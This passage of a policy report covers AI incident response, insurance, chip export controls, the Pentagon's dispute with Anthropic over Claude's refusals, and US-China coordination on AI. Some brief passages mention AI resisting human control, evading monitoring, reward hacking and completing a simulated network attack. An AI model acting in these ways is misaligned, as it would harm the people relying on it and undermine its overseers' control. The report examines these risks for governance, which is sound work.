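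Egan and colleagues also want AI developers to be members, and the 2026 incidents support this. An outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests in the Google, Meta and Anthropic cases, and Meta's incident involved a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. When several developers use the same contractor, each needs to hear quickly about the others' mistakes.

Companies will hesitate to share information if a report could end up in a lawsuit or with a competitor. People who report to the centre in good faith therefore need legal protection that won't lapse during a budget dispute, as the American law on sharing cyber threats did in 2025. The centre also needs to label each warning to show who may see it. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, uses a common labelling system and marked its bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) as safe for anyone to read. That bulletin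 is dated April 28, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and warnings about a live attack would have to go out much faster.

### Restoring service

Jackson argues that resilience gives a country an advantage, and therefore proposes practical measures at five levels. Many are borrowed from civil defence and the response to the September 11 attacks.

| Level | Limiting the damage | Keeping things running |
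|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | Give agents narrow, temporary access, and leave approval steps switched on | Keep some money in an account that no agent can reach |
| **Firms** | Limit how fast agents can act, log what they do and be able to halt them | Include AI failures in plans for keeping the business open |
| **Infrastructure operators** | Learn to tell agents' traffic from other traffic, and to block it | Preserve manual controls and older systems |
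| **States and localities** | Find out which local AI systems could affect other people | Have emergency communications that work without AI |
| **Nation** | Share warnings, educate the public and help firms with technical advice | Prepare for outbreaks, and share the cost of very large losses |

Some of these measures are cheap, such as limiting how many orders a purchasing agent can place. If a faulty agent places an order every second and nobody notices for three hours, the company has 10,800 unwanted orders. A limit of 20 an hour would reduce that to 60. Jackson also suggests a public hotline for reporting AI misbehaviour, modelled on the American campaign that asked people to report signs of terrorism. It could pick up problems that companies miss, although the original campaign produced many inaccurate tips.

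Other measures are expensive. A power company that keeps manual controls as a backup has to maintain them and pay staff to practise using them, which offsets some of the savings from AI. Data centres would need a way to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else, which is difficult with current designs. A firm that protects itself may still suffer if its suppliers don't, so it has less reason to pay. Jackson notes that scholars worried about the same problem after 2001 and recommended that businesses cooperate. For essential services, a regulator that requires a yearly rehearsal seems more dependable than cooperation.

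The CNAS plan is narrower than Jackson's. It deals mostly with what the federal government knows, how quickly it can change policy and how it would respond to an incident, so it is more useful to a minister designing an institution than to a hospital manager. Jackson's plan also covers job losses, reasoning that unrest among displaced workers would be a harm from AI like any other, and points to 2026 work by Ramzanali and Sitaraman for policies on that subject. The two approaches complement each other, but a government with little money should probably start with the emergency plan and the rehearsals, because they take months while a programme for displaced workers takes years.

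### Learning from it

Developers investigated most of the 2026 incidents themselves and chose what to publish. Anthropic missed a fourth case, which is a good reason to have someone else check even when a company is trying to be open. Egan and colleagues want a permanent mechanism for reviewing incidents. Jackson wants investigators who can quickly establish what happened when AI disrupts infrastructure, partly because customers won't trust the service again until somebody has explained the failure.

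The United States had a board that reviewed major cyberattacks, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at phone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board is a stronger model. Congress created it, it can demand records and testimony, and nobody may use its conclusions about the cause of an accident in a lawsuit for damages. That last rule makes it easier for people to admit mistakes.

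In Australia, by contrast, a taskforce led by the prime minister's department is reviewing how the government handles such incidents, and its findings will inform new AI legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government is also considering whether OpenAI committed an offence. Both inquiries are reasonable, but a company that may face prosecution will answer questions through its lawyers, so the safety investigators should work separately from the police. The government's minister also admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day, and she asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

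### What insurance can and cannot price

Insurance can pay for part of the recovery. It works best when losses are fairly common, limited in size and unlikely to happen to everyone at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because an AI agent makes a mistake. The insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the mistakes are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million in reserves is nearly always enough. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and a faulty update makes every copy fail together in 1% of years. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $1 billion, 50 times its reserves.

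The second case is a serious worry because many businesses rely on the same few models. Insurers also lack past data for pricing new risks. They can still sell limited cover for ordinary mistakes, capping each claim and requiring customers to restrict what their agents may do.

Jackson compares the situation with terrorism insurance after 2001, when many people feared that private insurers would stop covering attacks. Congress responded in 2002 with a public backstop. Under its current terms, the government pays 80% of insured losses above each insurer's own share once an attack is large enough, and total cover is capped at $100 billion a year. A similar scheme could keep AI insurance available, but it would also subsidise risky behaviour unless the government charged for it and insured only firms that met basic safety rules. It would also work only in a country rich enough to pay. Jackson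 accepts that conventional insurance suits the mild scenarios and that a country where AI costs more than it brings in would need something very different.

### Whether preparation excuses failure to prevent harm

A developer might spend less on safety if it expects taxpayers to clean up after it. If an accident costs $10 billion and public funds cover $9 billion, the developer bears only a tenth of the cost. Politicians may also be tempted to neglect prevention, since announcing a disaster exercise is easier than blocking a popular product. Jackson says plainly that resilience doesn't replace prevention, but a government can cite the rest of the paper and ignore that caveat.

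The objection is strong against public bailouts but much weaker against the other measures. Limiting an agent's permissions helps prevent accidents as well as contain them. Regulators can learn from incident reports which safeguards failed, and a discovery of that kind led to OpenAI's second pause. A government can deal with the bailout problem by recovering its costs from the responsible developer where it can, and by budgeting separately for prevention and response so that neither is cut to fund the other.

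Some harms can't be undone by any recovery plan. Nobody can take back model weights or private records once strangers have copied them. Vaccines and stockpiles can help a country through the early months of an engineered pandemic, but they can't reverse the deaths that occur before the vaccines arrive. Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme cases, such as an AI system that tries to stop people from regaining control. In those cases, the responders, their communications and the manual controls might all be among the first things to fail. For harms like these, a government has to rely on protecting the weights, testing models early and being able to stop training or a release in time.

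## Using chips, procurement and security to support national advantage

Guarding model weights keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and stops a rival from getting for free what a developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Governments also use export controls, military contracts and public money for data centres to get ahead in AI, but each of these can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending largely on which officials are in charge.

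### How chip export controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence to sell China any chip that exceeds performance limits set by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls also cover chipmaking machines, notably the most advanced ones from the Dutch company ASML. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect chips rerouted through third countries, and stop Chinese companies from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The controls themselves don't give officials a way to do any of these things.

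Renting computing power abroad became the main way around US export controls on AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

In January 2026, BIS also made it easier to sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The rule in the Federal Register requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the computing power exported may not exceed half of that shipped to customers in the United States.

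Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that will rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is less than 1% of the 100,000 chips in a leading developer's typical cluster.

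If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knew a licence was needed. Centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send nearly all advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

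The rule's legal basis is doubtful. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill that would give the agency authority over the practice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Congress hasn't passed the bill. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will decide applications case by case but hasn't explained what it will consider. A data centre in Malaysia therefore needs approval but can't find out how to get it, as was the case for American developers in June.

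### Whether the controls slow China down

US chip curbs will probably slow Chinese AI development for at least the next few years. The Chinese developer Moonshot trains its models mainly on chips it rents abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its last three releases came in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. At that pace the next would come around January 2027, but a person familiar with the company now expects it around the middle of that year.

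This is a forecast by unnamed people about a rule that had barely started. Z.ai's next flagship model is also late, but part of that delay is due to American companies getting better at blocking distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), not to the chip rule.

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that China should remain reliant on American technology, since cutting it off encourages it to build its own. Some evidence supports this. The Decoder reports that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker.

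But China can't yet make nearly enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China will make in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure for 2026 despite assuming very high production by Huawei.

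Controls on chipmaking machines seem to matter more than controls on chips, because a ban on chip sales gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but Huawei can't fill the orders without better machines. Supporters of controls add that Beijing had already decided to build its own chip supply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to outside pressure over time. If he is right, the controls give the United States a lead for some years but less influence afterwards.

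A longer lead makes AI safer only if developers use the time to take precautions. In the race models, a leader that is far ahead can take more of them, but the chip rules don't require American companies to do so. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that export controls also can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off,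 did so six or seven times.

### Protecting weights and research secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights needs no training run and far fewer chips. The copy comes without the developer's monitoring, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Theft therefore shrinks a country's lead and increases the danger of misuse. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to steal weights and describe five levels of protection. The top level should withstand the most capable states, but they expected developers to need years of work, and probably government help, to reach it.

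Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

Defences against copying can make it harder for outsiders to check a model. For example, a developer may hide a model's full written reasoning so that rivals can't train on it, but outside testers need to read that reasoning. A university team that sends 100,000 test questions may also lose its account because it looks much like a company attempting distillation.

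A government can reduce this conflict by approving outside testers and asking developers to exempt them from such limits. Testers can work on the developer's own computers, which avoids creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Officials should also decide separately whether to keep training methods and test results secret. Training methods may need to stay secret for years, but officials can usually tell the public that a model failed a safety test without revealing how to build one.

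### Public computing power, energy and talent

Governments also try to gain an advantage by paying for what developers need. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre nearly $40 billion. The European Union plans four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000.

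In principle, a government can attach safety conditions to this help. The United Arab Emirates gained access to advanced American chips by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. The United States could also have asked for incident reports or access for testers.

A condition works only if the developer badly needs what the government is offering. A start-up might accept an audit in exchange for a grant of 5,000 chips, but the owner of Colossus 2 would have little reason to. Conditions on public computing power will therefore mostly affect universities and small firms, whose models are usually the least dangerous. Electricity gives governments more influence over the largest developers, because even a company that can afford a $40 billion data centre has to get power to it. A government could offer faster grid connections to data centres whose owners accept outside audits.

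Some formal models show that more resources can also make a race more dangerous, so governments should attach the conditions to the first payment. Support for talent is easier to direct towards both goals. A government that pays for 500 doctoral places in AI could reserve 100 for testing and security, and give those students a year at its testing centre.

### Countries without a leading developer

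Most countries can't train a frontier model. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and everyone else 10%, according to Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute. They advise governments to choose between three approaches for each part of the AI supply chain:

- **Control** what would be too dangerous to lose, such as the computers that run hospital records.
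- **Steer** what they can influence through regulation, purchasing and standards.
- **Depend** on foreign suppliers for the rest, preferably on negotiated terms.

The paper treats failure to use the best foreign systems as one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. It came out in January 2026, five months before US export controls led Anthropic to switch off its best models for all customers, including allied ones. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after the shutdown, agree that independence is unattainable but take the risk of losing access more seriously. They compare AI with satellite navigation, where the possibility that the US would deny access to GPS in a crisis helped persuade its European allies to build Galileo.

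Their comparison of national programmes shows how much dependence remains even after heavy spending:

| Country or bloc | What it is building | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **United Arab Emirates** | A five-gigawatt campus and its own open-weight models | American chips and export terms |
| **European Union** | Four or five large computing centres | Imported chips, and electricity at about twice the American price |
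| **India** | Models for Indian languages, used in health and education | Foreign capital and chips |
| **Japan** | Some domestic models and computers to fall back on | Global supply chains |
| **Kenya** | A data centre campus that runs on geothermal power | Foreign platforms and hardware |

A smaller country can protect itself fairly cheaply against losing access to foreign models by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers for essential services. Nobody can withdraw that copy, but it will be weaker than the best closed models, and China could decide to stop releasing new open-weight models. Countries can also pool their computing power or negotiate a notice period before a supplier cuts them off. A good testing centre lets a country check the models it imports and gives foreign developers a reason to cooperate. Britain has gained influence over American models this way without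 building a competing model.

### The government as a customer

A large buyer can set requirements that are not in law. A defence ministry, for example, might buy only models whose developers share their test results, keep logs and report serious incidents. Other customers would often benefit too, because selling everyone the same product is cheaper. But a buyer can also use its power to get a safeguard removed, and critics see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example.

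In June 2024, the Defense Department signed a contract to use Anthropic's Claude in classified work. Dean Ball told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the contract restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and in weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with almost the same terms. That autumn, the department's research chief, Emil Michael, decided the terms were too onerous, and the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except the two on surveillance and weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

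On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on March 3. His department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

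Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, a judge ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the first law covered sabotage by an adversary and didn't apply to a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic had done this by training restrictions into Claude, whatever its reasons.

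The government mainly argues that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces operate. The court's majority also accepted the practical concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, because Claude had already refused some tasks that government users requested, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

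Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, and that the government was punishing the company for its views on AI safety. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, also thought the majority had read the law too broadly, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 and that the government opposed it on November 18.

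Both sides have a reasonable case on the contract. An army can't plan around software that might refuse an order, and it is entitled to buy from someone else. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Ball points out that American agencies can legally buy private data about citizens and analyse it. Until recently they had too few analysts to analyse everyone's data, but AI removes that obstacle.

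The designation is much harder to defend than cancelling the contract would have been. The department gave itself six months to stop using a product it called an urgent risk. The ruling could also discourage safeguards in general, because a developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has changed how the model works in the same sense. A better contract would list every kind of task the model will refuse, and the department would test for other refusals before relying on the model.

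### The school in Minab

On February 28, the day after the announcement about Anthropic, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Maven contained Claude, which helped rank targets and draft legal justifications.

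The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military.

Pentagon investigators reportedly found that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time for checks, and that the department had cut staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir replied that others are responsible for the data and any gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. The company has since built tools to look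 for such errors.

The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so these details come from unnamed officials. Nobody has shown that AI chose the school, or that Claude played any part in that particular strike. Former military officials have blamed people for feeding the system old data. They may be right, but that doesn't excuse how the armed forces used AI. Staff relied on the software to catch old data, but the company that made it didn't consider that its job.

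A rule against fully autonomous weapons, such as the one Anthropic wanted, wouldn't have prevented the strike, because people made the final decision. Their checks became more important because the United States was moving fast, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 100 of 1,000 listed targets were wrong, checks that caught 99% of the errors would leave one bad target, while rushed checks that caught 90% would leave ten.

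Before an army adopts a system like Maven, independent testers could plant 50 known errors in its data and count how many the staff and software together catch at wartime speed. If nobody has checked a target's record within, say, 90 days, the system could block that target until a named officer approves it. These checks would slow operations somewhat. After a serious failure, investigators from outside the chain of command should report to the legislature, with a public version that leaves out military secrets.

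### Keeping safety findings out of the bargaining

The Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, also promotes American exports, licenses chip sales and houses CAISI. An official there could be tempted to exaggerate a danger to win a concession, or to play one down while a trade delegation is selling the model abroad, and dividing responsibility for these decisions makes both harder to do.

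| Tool | Who should hold it | Who should judge the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip export controls** | An export control office with published criteria | A testing centre that measures foreign models but doesn't decide on licences |
| **Security of weights** | Developers, with help from a cybersecurity agency | Outside teams that try to break in |
| **Public computing power and energy** | The economic or energy ministry | Auditors who check that developers meet the conditions |
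| **Procurement** | The department that will use the product | A separate agency, if the buyer wants to bar a supplier from other people's contracts |
| **Military use** | Commanders and ministers | Independent testers before use, and independent investigators after a failure |

The testing centre should sign and date its finding and send it to the responsible legislative committees before ministers start negotiating with the company. Ministers may then decide that a danger is worth accepting, for example because the armed forces urgently need the model. They would have to give their reason in writing and couldn't change the finding to fit it.

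A restriction imposed because of a danger should end when testers find that the danger has gone or when the restriction's time limit runs out. A company shouldn't be able to change the restriction by agreeing to lower its prices or drop a lawsuit. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can cancel its own contract, but it should need another agency's evidence of a real threat before it can stop others from using the product.

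Testers also need protection from commercial pressure. Officials with export or investment targets shouldn't see a draft finding before the company does, and staff who think someone has suppressed a result need a legal way to tell an inspector general. These rules will sometimes slow a negotiation or embarrass a minister. In an emergency, the government could still impose a short hold first, with the written finding due within days.

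## Dealing with rival and allied countries

A national institution can make AI safer at home, but its government may drop the safety rules if it thinks a rival won't match them. How long the rules last therefore depends partly on what the government can find out about its rival.

### When two countries can hold back

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or to hold back, which means delaying models until they have tested them properly. The payoffs below are invented. Country A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

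| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 6.

The result changes if racing is dangerous enough. If a country that races alone expects accidents to cut its payoff from 8 to 5, it does better to hold back, provided its rival does too. Each country should then hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

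Checks can make restraint worthwhile even when racing alone would bring 8. Suppose each country has a chance *q* of catching the other cheating early enough to join the race, which leaves both with 2. Cheating is then worth 8 − 6*q* on average, less than the 6 from holding back if *q* is above one third. Better checks also reduce the trust a country needs, because it loses less if its rival cheats:

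| Chance of catching a cheat | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 33% or less | Holding back never pays |
| 40% | More than 60% |
| 50% | More than 33% |
| 80% | More than 7% |
| 95% | More than 1% |

These figures hold only if the country that held back can still catch up. That may be impossible if its rival has trained AI models in secret for a year, so a country with a long lead can accept slower checks than one that is barely ahead. False alarms also raise the detection rate needed. If an honest country has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused and drawn into a race, holding back is worth only 5.6 to it, and the chance of catching a cheat has to exceed 40% instead of 33%.

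### Four institutions built on computing power

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could provide such checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Institution | What it would do | What it demands of a national body |
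|---|---|---|
| **Domestic regulation** | Make developers report large training runs in advance and perhaps get approval | Assess risks before training, audit data centres and test models |
| **International AI agency** | Set common safeguards, monitor compliance and share AI's benefits | Use common test methods and accept outside monitoring |
| **Secure Chips Agreement** | Let only countries that comply with the safeguards import the best chips | Register chips, trace who has them and audit them at random |
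| **Allied public-private partnership** | Train frontier models jointly at secure sites, led by the United States | Protect the sites and share decisions with allies |

Data centres are hard to hide, and Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. Auditors might not need to see a developer's secrets. In one proposal, they would send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditors wouldn't learn what it is computing.

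The international agency would both promote AI and inspect it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Combining these roles has a poor record in national regulators, but in an international agency, promotion would give countries a reason to accept inspection. Of the 193 UN member states, 178 belong to the IAEA.

Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive otherwise. The usual threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024 was 10²⁶ operations, and Belfield expected it to rise. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Inspectors who looked only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of a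 leading developer's models that year.

The chip agreement also needs a reward that a rival wants. American controls restrict China's access to chips without offering it more chips in return for safety inspections. Such an offer will lose value as China makes more of its own.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain rivals without a treaty. They think a state won't let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence if it can sabotage the project first. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If each side expects this, neither gains much by racing for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more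 stable, they suggest agreeing which actions would provoke which response, and building data centres away from cities.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the rival succeeds, possibly on ambiguous evidence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold stresses how hard it is to see a rival's progress. Spies might count chips accurately but miss a better algorithm, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project.

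The evidence from 2026 supports this objection. METR needed internal records and staff interviews to establish that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and a foreign intelligence service would have to work that out without the company's help. Deterrence by sabotage therefore requires much the same information as an agreement to hold back, but a mistaken act of sabotage could start a war. If the developer has copies of the model elsewhere, sabotage may only delay the project.

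### The proposals to pace development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in September 2026 to slow AI development without stopping it (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make models safer.

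A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and speed limits. Under this plan, every frontier developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days for now, and has postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

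In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as developers showed that they had adequate safeguards.

A shared limit on AI capability can erase a country's lead, while a limit on the speed of development roughly preserves it. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead of its rival when it reaches a capability limit, and has to stay there for a year. The rival catches up seven months later. If both countries' developers instead have to wait an extra 90 days before building each new model, the gap stays roughly the same. A country that is behind should therefore prefer a limit on capability, and the leader should prefer a limit on speed.

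Axios reported that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. But the delays would hurt Anthropic too, and a law could exempt small developers by applying only above a spending threshold. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic also wrote the standards or chose the evaluators.

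A harder criticism to answer, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it delayed anything, because only the company's documents record the original and new dates. If American officials can't verify a pause in San Francisco, Chinese officials have even less reason to believe in it.

### A yardstick that developers can get around

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Developers usually track it as pre-training loss, and lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors, because a shared measure seemed more urgent to him (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

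In a reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures too but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index:

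| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If they reward the wrong things during that training, a model may learn to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

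Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and reviews by evaluators inside the company. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder for two rival governments to agree on. A single number is simpler, though a foreign inspector would still need access to the model, or to a tester both sides trusted, to confirm it.

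### Where countries already cooperate

Allied testing bodies have worked together since 2024 in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had done. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

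In the network's joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare results. This shows whether a score depends on the language of the questions or the way each institute runs the test. Belfield expects a common method to become a standard in practice once national regulators adopt it. He also suggests that institutes specialise; one could focus on biological risks, for example. Chatham House also proposes using the network as a base for rapid-response teams, because its members already have research ties and some share intelligence.

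Countries that cooperate on standards also compete over them. China and the United States both take part in the main international committee on AI standards, run by ISO and IEC. Both benefit from a common security test, but each would prefer the one its own companies already use. The US government has made this competition official policy by instructing CAISI to secure American dominance of AI standards. A country can pursue this advantage without weakening the standard, as long as the test still finds security problems.

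During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both commitments appear in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and in the White House statement in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the leaders would use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in its announcement. The two countries will need more precise shared terms than these to decide what counts as an incident.

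US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Neither account explains how one country would check the other's weapons.

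Officials had not publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Those details matter because a warning between nuclear powers could be missed as easily as OpenAI's warning to Australia, which went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

### What China says it wants

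Chinese official documents treat loss of control over AI as a serious danger. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On November 3, China's economic planning agency had also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle.

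China also wants a larger say in setting AI rules. In July 2025, its government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international cooperation on safety and more help for developing countries. This serves China's diplomatic interests, since many of those countries do not belong to the allied network of institutes.

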